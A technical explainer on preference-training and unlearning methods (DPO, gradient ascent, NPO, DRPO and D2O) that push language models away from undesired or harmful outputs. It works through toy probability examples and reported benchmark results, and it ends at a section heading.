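# Training language models to move away from whole distributions of undesired outputs

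## How preference training changes the probabilities of a model's answers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every piece of text that could follow a given input. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then use preference training to make answers people like more probable and answers people dislike less probable. Most preference training methods work on single answers or on pairs, raising the probability of one answer and lowering that of another.

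A smaller family of methods treats undesired answers as samples from a probability distribution and trains the model to move away from the whole distribution. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), in *Negating Negatives*. The hope is that this will also make harmful answers that appear in no dataset rarer.

### The probability of a whole answer

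The input to a model is the prompt, written $x$, and the text that comes back is the answer, $y$. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "learning" may be one token, or "learn" and "-ing" may be two, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. At each position the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

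$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The product becomes tiny over hundreds of tokens, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

A training set can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Zeng and colleagues give the Llama 3 model's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{51}$ strings of just ten tokens. A model can still give sensible probabilities to text that was not in its training data. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that similar contexts receive similar internal representations, so what the model learns in one carries over to the other. For the same reason, training on one answer can change the probability of another.

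Preference training borrows the term "policy", written $\pi$, from reinforcement learning for a language model treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before preference training. Dividing the policy's probability for an answer by the reference model's gives the factor by which training has changed that probability.

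A toy case keeps the arithmetic small. One prompt has exactly four possible answers, with these probabilities under the reference model:

| Answer | Description | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | safe and useful | 0.40 |
| B | a refusal | 0.20 |
| C | harmful, in the training data | 0.30 |
| D | harmful, absent from the training data | 0.10 |

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so a policy and its reference model have two divergences:

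$$\text{forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

These names follow *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026). Usage varies; for example, Zeng and colleagues call KL(policy, reference) "forward".

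Forward and reverse KL differ in practice because forward KL weights the sum by the reference model's probabilities and reverse KL weights it by the policy's. Forward KL therefore penalizes a policy for abandoning answers that the reference model would give. *TMPO* (2026) explains term by term that this penalty grows to infinity as the policy's probability for such an answer goes to zero, while an answer with zero probability under the policy adds nothing to reverse KL. Suppose training removes C and D completely and leaves A at 0.67 and B at 0.33. The reverse KL is then 0.51 and the forward KL is infinite. If C and D instead keep one percent of their old probability, the reverse KL is 0.49 and the forward KL is 1.54.

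Reverse KL penalizes the opposite fault, producing text that the reference model finds improbable. If the example includes a fifth string, a piece of gibberish with a reference probability of one in a million, and the policy produces it ten percent of the time while the probabilities of the other answers shrink in proportion, the reverse KL is 1.06 and the forward KL is only 0.11. Researchers describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. In training meant to delete answers, a forward KL penalty toward the original model protects its harmful answers from vanishing as much as its good ones.

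### Direct Preference Optimization

Preference data usually consist of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to numerical scores. It supposes that every answer has a reward $r(x, y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

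Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy to earn a high average reward, minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

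$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, a reward of 0 for A and B, and a reward of −3 for C and D, the best policy gives C a probability of 0.024 and D a probability of 0.008. D's probability also falls because the reward function assigns D a low reward, whether or not D appears in the collected data.

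Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the policy, with no separate reward model:

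$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \Big[ \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big) \Big], \qquad \hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward: positive if training has made an answer more probable than it was, negative if less. (Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the same loss with a factor $1/\beta$ in front, which changes its scale and leaves its minimum where it was.)

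The gradient, the direction in which training changes the loss, shows what happens to each pair:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big) \big( \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

Each step raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights the step by how wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair. The weight is 0.88 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the preferred answer's, and 0.12 when it is 2 lower. The implicit reward depends on how far each answer's probability has moved from the reference model's, so the pair of A and C begins with a weight of one half even though A starts out more probable. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight the model can degenerate.

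### What the pair (A, C) leaves open

Take A as the preferred answer and C as the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is

$$L = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(C)/0.30}{\pi(A)/0.40}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

D does not appear in it, and neither does B. The loss depends only on the ratio between A and C, so very different policies can score the same (here with $\beta = 1$):

| | A | B | C | D | Harmful in total | Loss |
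|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| Policy 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.065 |

Policy 2 is more dangerous than the model it started from, and its loss is just as low as policy 1's.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the argument with three answers in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Their reference model gives a probability of 0.5 to each answer in the pair and zero to a third, unseen answer. A policy that gives 0.1 to the preferred answer, zero to the rejected answer and 0.9 to the unseen answer minimises the DPO loss. RLHF could never produce this policy, because its formula multiplies each answer's reference probability, which keeps the unseen answer at zero. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes the example, arguing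 that DPO training also keeps an answer at zero if the reference model puts it there. The paper is right that a policy can minimise a loss without training ever reaching it. But a softmax over finite logits gives no string a probability of exactly zero, and D starts at 0.10, so the rebuttal does not apply here.

Where does training arrive, then? If each of the four answers had a logit of its own, the DPO gradient would raise A's logit, lower C's by the same amount and leave the other two alone. D's probability would still change, because the four must sum to one. By the time A is twenty times as probable as C, the policy stands at about 0.80 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.05 for D. D has halved, but so has B. The harmful answer and the refusal shrink in exact proportion, since nothing in the data distinguishes them. (Had C begun more probable than A, both would at first have grown.)

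Real models share their parameters across answers, so the change in D's probability also depends on which answers D resembles. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this on 64 prompts. One training step on a single pair barely changed the probabilities of unrelated answers but raised those of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. With many pairs, the updates interfered with one another. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, so the problem also occurs in actual training.

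*Rethinking DPO* (2025) also found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers gradually declined during training. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), Mouiche and Bahi report where the probability went in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.35, as intended, but that of preferred answers also fell, by 11.90, which divides a probability by roughly 150,000. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.55, more than that of rejected ones, while that of the model's most probable output rose by 5.85. On this evidence, DPO tends to lower the probability of an unseen answer, harmful or harmless, unless the answer is already among the model's most probable, in which case DPO may raise it.

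### Scoring a distribution, and estimating the score

DPO is an instance-level objective. Its loss is an average over a dataset, but each term scores the two answers of one pair. A distribution-level objective scores an average over a distribution, or compares two distributions. For the methods at issue, one of the two is usually the undesired distribution, $\mu$, the source of the negatives, meaning the answers labelled undesired. A natural score for a distribution $q$ is its average implicit reward:

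$$\hat r(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

D2O builds its loss on averages of this kind.

Using a distribution of undesired answers accounts for D only if $\mu$ gives D some weight. If the negatives come from the dataset, $\mu$ puts all its weight on C. The average implicit reward of $\mu$ is then −2.30 under policy 1 and −2.71 under policy 2 (again with $\beta = 1$), so policy 2 appears to have moved further from harm. If the negatives are instead harmful answers generated by the reference model, $\mu$ gives C a weight of 0.75 and D a weight of 0.25. The averages become −1.82 and −1.63, which correctly show that policy 1 has moved further from harm.

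Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a real model, because the sum runs over infinitely many strings. The standard method is to draw $M$ answers from the distribution, compute the quantity for each and take the mean. This estimate is right on average and its variance falls as $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. A small sample can give a negative estimate of the KL divergence, although the true value is never negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) examine this method in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* and reduce its variance by sampling the text so far, then summing exactly over every possible next token. This sum is feasible because the vocabulary is finite.

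It also matters where the samples come from. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, which developers can generate once and reuse. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers, and the policy changes with every update. Samples from the current model are on-policy; samples from an older model or another source are off-policy. On-policy samples contain a trap, which Amos points out. If a program draws answers from the policy, holds them fixed and differentiates their average log-ratio, the expected gradient is zero:

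$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A policy cannot make all of its own answers more probable at once, so an average that looks like a training signal may not move the policy in any direction by itself.

Finally, a sample can miss unlikely answers. Ten answers drawn from the reference model in the example will include no D about 35 percent of the time. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a thousand, ten draws will miss it 99 percent of the time.

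## Pushing down single bad answers: gradient ascent, NPO and DRPO

The most direct way to train a model on undesired answers is to run ordinary training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on each answer in a dataset, which makes the answer more probable. Gradient ascent raises that loss on answers that developers want to be rid of. It needs no preferred answers, and it amounts to minimising

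$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mu}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The technique comes from unlearning, which is training that removes the influence of chosen data from a finished model. Developers use unlearning when a model has memorised private records or copyrighted books and retraining from scratch without them would cost too much. Training on the data raised its probability, so steps in the opposite direction might undo the effect.

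This loss has no lower bound. The logarithm of a probability falls to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero, so a single negative can lower the average without limit, whatever happens to the other answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in terms of distributions. Up to a constant, minimising $L_{\mathrm{GA}}$ means maximising $\mathrm{KL}(\mu, \pi)$, the divergence of the policy from the undesired distribution, which has no upper bound.

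The unbounded loss does more damage because the steps grow as the answer becomes less likely. The derivative of $\log \pi(y)$ with respect to the answer's own logit is $1 - \pi(y)$. In ordinary training, this shrinks as the model learns the answer and $\pi(y)$ rises towards one, but in gradient ascent it grows towards its maximum as $\pi(y)$ falls towards zero. An answer with a probability of 0.30 gets a push of 0.70, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets a push of 0.999. This happens because the negatives are off-policy. If the model generated its own negatives, it would hardly ever produce the answer at 0.001, so training would rarely push it down further.

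Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse. They used gradient ascent alone to make a model forget ten of 200 fictional authors. The model's general ability soon fell to zero. Its forgetting score improved briefly and then fell too, and by the end the model was producing gibberish.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), starts from the DPO loss and drops the preferred answer. Only the implicit reward of the negative remains:

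$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss for a pair whose preferred answer always has an implicit reward of zero, as if training never changed its probability. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss above zero, which it approaches as the negative's probability goes to zero. Without the 1, the formula is gradient ascent, apart from a constant factor and a term that does not depend on the policy.

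Gradient ascent is also the limit of NPO as $\beta$ goes to zero. If $R = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, then $\log(1 + e^{\beta R})$ is close to $\log 2 + \beta R/2$ for small $\beta$. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives a constant plus $R$, and $R$ is the gradient ascent loss minus a term that training cannot change.

The gradients differ by one factor:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\big[W\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2\,\pi(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

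At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so $W$ is 1. $W$ shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was at the start, and it shrinks faster when $\beta$ is larger. When an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $W$ is 0.02 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$.

The four-answer example shows the effect. Let C be the only negative, give each answer its own logit, and take one step of size 1. C's logit falls by 0.70, and every other logit rises by that answer's probability: 0.40 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for D. After the softmax the policy stands at 0.54, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.10. Gradient ascent and NPO give the same result here, because $W$ is 1 at the first step. At the second step $W$ is 0.62 (with $\beta = 1$) and the two methods part:

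| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Either method, 1 step | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| NPO, 5 steps | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent, 10 steps | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 0.00000002 | 0.0001 |
| NPO, 10 steps | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Ten steps of gradient ascent eliminate C and nearly eliminate B, the refusal, even though nobody labelled B as bad. The probability moves to whichever answer is already the most probable, which in this example is A, the useful one. NPO also favours A, but B still has a meaningful probability after ten steps.

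Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. For a single negative, gradient ascent lowers the log-ratio $R$ at a roughly constant speed $k$, so $R$ is about $-kt$ after $t$ steps. NPO multiplies this speed by $W$, which is close to $2e^{\beta R}$ once the answer is rare, so $R$ is about $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + 2k\beta t)$. NPO therefore needs a number of steps exponential in $t$ to lower $R$ as far as gradient ascent does in $t$ steps. The answer's probability decays like $t^{-1/\beta}$ under NPO and like $e^{-kt}$ under gradient ascent.

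The theorem covers logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, with nearly unrelated training examples and at least as many parameters as examples. It is good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence about a language model with billions of shared parameters. The theorem also shows that NPO still diverges. The NPO loss reaches its minimum only when the undesired answer has zero probability, so the method slows the drift but does not stop it.

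### The TOFU experiments

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is a benchmark built on 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. The authors do not exist, so a model can only learn about them from this dataset. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model, on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. They compared the result with a retrained model, another copy trained only on the remaining authors, to see how close it came to perfect forgetting.

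Zhang and colleagues measured forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models differ in how strongly they favour wrong answers over right ones on the forgotten authors. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference, which they count as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. They ran each method for ten epochs (passes over the data) with five random seeds and plotted its results at the epoch where forget quality peaked. This makes gradient ascent look better than it otherwise would, because the plot leaves out what happens after that epoch.

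Several methods also had a retain loss, which is ordinary training on data that the model should keep. The results depended on how much the model had to forget:

| Share of authors to forget | Methods with forget quality above 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | only the NPO variants |
| 10 percent | only NPO with a retain loss, if utility is to survive |
| 20 and 30 percent | only NPO with a retain loss |
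| 50 percent | none at equal weights (NPO with a retain loss reached about 0.001); NPO with five times the weight on the retain loss |

In the last case, model utility was above 0.55. With a retain weight of 12, NPO passed the threshold even for 90 percent of the authors.

The retain loss accounted for much of this. Zhang and colleagues varied its weight when forgetting 10 percent of the data. They expected a higher weight to improve utility, and were surprised that it also improved forget quality up to a weight of 2, after which forget quality fell. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it. Consistent with this, the model answered questions about a forgotten author in fluent sentences that followed the usual pattern but had the wrong details. D2O uses answers that the model itself generates for a similar stabilising effect.

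Zhang and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the forgotten questions. It grew rapidly under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO, and the models that unlearned better had moderate divergence. This evidence suggests that maximising the divergence, as some earlier methods did, was a mistake. The goal is to match the retrained model's distribution, which is a finite distance from the original.

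### How NPO has held up

Later work uses NPO as a standard baseline and is harder on it. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, ran it on the 5 percent TOFU task, seemingly without a retain loss, and saw model utility fall from 0.76 to 0.11. They also tested it on MUSE, a benchmark in which the model must forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. These are much larger bodies of text. Utility there is a score for knowledge that the model should have kept:

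| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.63 | 69.40 |
| Retrained without the data | 55.25 | 69.04 |
| NPO alone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 42.37 | 10.57 |

The figure of 42.37 for News makes NPO look slightly better than it is, because the model also kept much of what it was meant to forget. It scored 45.02 on knowledge of the unwanted articles, compared with 31.73 for the retrained model.

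Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to treating every word of an answer as bad. Most of the words in "She was born in Kuwait City" are harmless, but a loss on the full sentence makes all of them less probable. To test this explanation, they had ChatGPT mark the words that carried the unwanted information and applied NPO only to those. This helped, but utility still fell by 74 percent, and the harmless words became less probable even though the loss no longer included them. Penalizing harmless words therefore explains only part of the damage, and the rest looks like spillover through shared parameters. Their own method lowers the logits of the unwanted words directly and trains the model to keep the others. On TOFU it kept far more utility than NPO at a similar forget quality, but on MUSE, without a retain loss, its utility was also zero.

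Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) are more positive about NPO in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Their coarse ratings put preference-based unlearning, the family that includes NPO, high on preserving utility and medium on robust forgetting, and gradient ascent low on utility and high on forgetting. The high utility rating is plausible for small forget sets with a retain loss, but Zhou and colleagues' results show that it does not hold for large ones. The medium forgetting rating is what one would expect from a loss that pushes an answer down less once it is rare.

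### Reusing old negatives

NPO limits its updates by comparing the policy with a reference model. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same difficulty in a more general setting, where training uses good and bad samples together and reuses the same stored samples many times. Each sample has a fixed weight, positive for good and negative for bad, that multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. As training proceeds, the stored bad samples become outdated because the current model has almost stopped making those mistakes.

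Their central quantity is remoteness, $D = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is large when the current policy rarely produces the sample. Each step on a good sample lowers its remoteness, and the next step on it is no stronger than the last, so learning settles down on its own. A step on a bad sample raises its remoteness, and the next step is at least as strong, so learning from bad samples does not settle down on its own.

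The overall effect on the policy depends on the balance between positive and negative samples. Let $p$ be the total weight of the positive samples, $q$ the total weight of the negatives, and $\rho = q/p$. Let $m_+$ be the point where the policy would settle if trained on the positive samples alone, and $m_-$ the weighted average of the negatives.

| Ratio | Behaviour of the policy |
|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ | settles at $m_+$ |
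| $0 < \rho < 1$ | settles beyond $m_+$, on the side away from the negatives, if such a policy exists |
| $\rho = 1$ | drifts at constant speed without end (unless $m_+ = m_-$) |
| $\rho > 1$ | has no stable resting point |

Between 0 and 1 the resting point is

$$m^* = m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho}\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

When the negative weight is half the positive weight ($\rho = 0.5$), the policy overshoots the positive target by the full distance between $m_+$ and $m_-$. At $\rho = 0.9$, it overshoots by nine times that distance. A moderate overshoot can help. Huo and colleagues gradually raised $\rho$ in a controlled task whose best action lay beyond the positive samples. Reward on new cases first rose above what positive samples alone could achieve, then declined, and the policy collapsed at the highest ratios.

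The condition "if such a policy exists" matters most for language models, where $m_+$, $m_-$ and $m^*$ are lists of probabilities. Suppose A is the only positive sample, with weight 1, and C the only negative, with weight 0.5. The formula gives A a probability of 2 and C a probability of −1, which no policy can assign. With one logit per answer, a resting point exists only if every answer has more positive than negative weight. An answer that appears only among the negatives fails this condition, so training pushes it down forever, however small its negative weight.

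The damage depends on the kind of policy. A Gaussian policy draws a continuous action, such as the forces on a robot's joints, from a bell curve whose centre the network sets. The gradient with respect to the centre is proportional to the distance between the centre and the sample, so each push away from a bad action makes the next push larger, and the distance grows geometrically. A categorical policy chooses from a finite list, as a language model does for each token. The gradient with respect to the sample's logit never exceeds 1, but it does not shrink as training continues, so the probability of the bad action decays exponentially, as C's does under gradient ascent in the example. The danger for language models is therefore damage that builds up over many steps rather than suddenly.

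Huo and colleagues' method, Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), leaves the positive samples alone and multiplies the weight of each negative by an exponential taper:

$$\omega(D) = \exp\left(-\lambda \left[\frac{D - \tau}{c}\right]_+\right)$$

The bracket $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero, so a bad sample keeps its full weight until its remoteness passes the threshold $\tau$, after which the weight decays at a rate set by $\lambda$ and $c$. The program recomputes $D$ under the current policy at each step. It treats $\omega$ as a constant when taking the gradient, because otherwise training could lower the loss by changing the weight.

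For a Gaussian policy, the taper guarantees that the centre stays within a finite distance of the positive target, whatever the ratio $\rho$. For a categorical policy, it only slows the decay of a negative's probability from exponential to $t^{-c/\lambda}$. A simpler remedy is to scale down all negatives by a constant $\alpha$, but this works only if $\alpha q$ is smaller than $p$, and it weakens useful negatives along with stale ones. Another is to add a penalty that ties the policy to a reference model. This works when the penalty's strength exceeds $q - p$, but it also pulls the policy back from useful overshoot.

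Once an answer is rare, NPO and DRPO both weight it by a power of its current probability. NPO's weight is about $2(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}$, and DRPO's is proportional to $\pi^{\lambda/c}$. The methods differ mainly in where the weight starts to shrink, which NPO sets relative to each answer's probability under the reference model and DRPO sets by a threshold that developers choose. To keep the rest of the model intact, both leave a harmful answer more probable than gradient ascent would.

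Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), by Le Roux and colleagues, is closely related. REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm for policies, multiplies the gradient of each sample's log-probability by its reward. TOPR does the same for samples with a positive reward, but for negative samples it also multiplies by $\min(\pi/\mu, 1)$, where $\mu$ is here the model that generated the data. Once an answer has become less likely than it was under $\mu$, the expected push on it is proportional to its current probability, as if the model being trained had generated it. Le Roux and colleagues show that any fixed minimum weight on the negatives will eventually ruin the model. Huo and colleagues show that the TOPR weight is an exponential taper with a rate of 1 and a threshold equal to the sample's remoteness under $\mu$. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for many steps on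 stored answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain REINFORCE made the model much worse. With PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignores a negative once its probability has fallen by a set fraction, the model stopped improving. DPO did better than both, and TOPR did much better than DPO.

### What the DRPO experiments found

Huo and colleagues first tested whether distance from the policy causes the instability. In an artificial task with a Gaussian policy, they created equally bad actions at different distances from the policy. Removing the nearby negatives had little effect on the collapse, but removing or capping the distant ones prevented it across 20 random seeds. Scaling down all the negatives also prevented it, so the total size of the push matters as well as its source. This is a clean experiment, but it concerns the Gaussian case, where the steps keep growing as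 samples get more distant.

The test on a language model used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine four given numbers to reach a target. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which is very small. Each of the 6,000 training puzzles came with one correct solution and 9 to 16 wrong ones that a program had written, and the set never changed during 1,200 training steps. The results on new puzzles, in percent, were:

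| Method | Solved at the first try | Solved within eight tries | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | 7.62 | 15.72 | 99.40 |
| TOPR variant | 7.53 | 14.41 | 99.14 |
| AsymRE | 6.80 | 14.38 | 99.48 |
| DPO | 2.32 | 8.48 | 66.24 |

Huo and colleagues started DPO from a model they had already trained on correct solutions, which solved 10 to 14 percent of problems within eight tries. DPO made the model worse at every setting of $\beta$ they tried, and a third of its answers were no longer valid arithmetic. DPO's own weighting did not prevent the harm from repeatedly using the same negatives.

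The advantage of DRPO over the other methods is much less certain. Training on the correct solutions alone solved 14.0 percent within eight tries, so the wrong answers added 1.7 points at best. That figure comes from two random seeds and the best of many settings. AsymRE, which subtracts an adjustable baseline from the reward, did best when wrong answers had a weight of exactly zero. The TOPR variant compared each answer with a reference model trained alongside the policy, because the wrong answers came from a program rather than a model, so this does not test TOPR as Le Roux and colleagues designed it.

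The winning version of DRPO also differs from the method's description in that no negative kept its full weight. Its threshold was zero, and remoteness, here averaged over the tokens of an answer, is never below zero. With the chosen settings, a wrong answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.52, and one whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.05 gets about 0.06. The experiment therefore supports pushing hardest on mistakes that the model is still likely to make, but it provides little evidence on whether nearby negatives should keep their full weight.

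On nine simulated robot tasks, DRPO effectively tied with the best older method, scoring 698.8 in total against 698.5, a figure Huo and colleagues took from published results. None of these tasks involves harmful text, and a model that still occasionally gives a wrong sum does little harm, unlike one that occasionally gives a dangerous answer. Huo and colleagues also note that remoteness alone cannot show whether a rare negative example is obsolete or still useful for training.

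## Distributional Dispreference Optimization: the loss and what it approximates

NPO sets the implicit reward of the preferred side to zero, so its loss does not determine which outputs should gain the probability that undesired outputs lose. D2O replaces that zero with the average implicit reward of several answers the model itself generated.

Duan and colleagues designed the method for safety datasets in which the preferred answers are often harmful too. In 47 percent of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset they trained on, both answers are unsafe. On these pairs, DPO makes the better unsafe answer more probable. D2O discards the preferred answers and keeps only answers that people labelled unsafe.

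### The loss, term by term

Each training prompt $x$ comes with one human-labelled negative, $y_l$. The model generates $K$ further answers to the same prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_K$, which are the anchor samples. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{-}(y_i \mid x)} \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{+}(y_l \mid x)}$$

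The loss falls as the margin $m$ rises, and $m$ rises when the anchors become more probable or the negative becomes less probable. The sampled answers therefore serve as the acceptable examples, and people supply the undesired ones.

| Symbol | Role | Value in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | number of anchors per prompt | 11 |
| $\beta$ | weight on the anchors | 0.1 |
| $\alpha$ | weight on the negative | 0.1 |
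| $\pi_{-}$ | reference model for the anchors, meant to be the more harmful one | the original model |
| $\pi_{+}$ | reference model for the negative, meant to be the less harmful one, such as the model from the previous epoch | the original model |

The method depends on the anchors being less harmful than the negatives on average, but nobody checks them. To make this more likely, Duan and colleagues put an instruction before the prompt when they sampled the anchors, such as a request to avoid anything dangerous or illegal. They used eleven instructions and drew one anchor with each. Training leaves the instructions out, so the model learns to answer the bare prompt the way it answered the prompt with an instruction.

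Both reference models are frozen, so choosing different ones changes $m$ only by a constant. This affects the size of each update but not its direction. Suppose the margin is 0 when the original model serves as both references, and a partly trained $\pi_{+}$ makes the negative 100 times rarer than the original model does. Using this $\pi_{+}$ lowers the margin by 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46, which raises the weight on the update from 0.50 to 0.61. With a less harmful $\pi_{+}$, training therefore keeps pushing down the probability of answers that are already rare.

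The general form of the loss takes $M$ negatives $y'_1, \dots, y'_M$ from the undesired distribution $\mu$ and averages over them too:

$$m = \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{-}(y_i \mid x)} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log\frac{\pi(y'_j \mid x)}{\pi_{+}(y'_j \mid x)}$$

Duan and colleagues use $M = 1$, so each term of the loss compares a group of anchors with a single negative. D2O as they trained it is therefore distribution-level on the acceptable side and instance-level on the undesired side. A harmful answer that is absent from the data, like D in the four-answer example, can enter the loss only as an anchor, so the loss pushes its probability up when it should push it down.

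### From Generation with Distributional Control to Lemma 1

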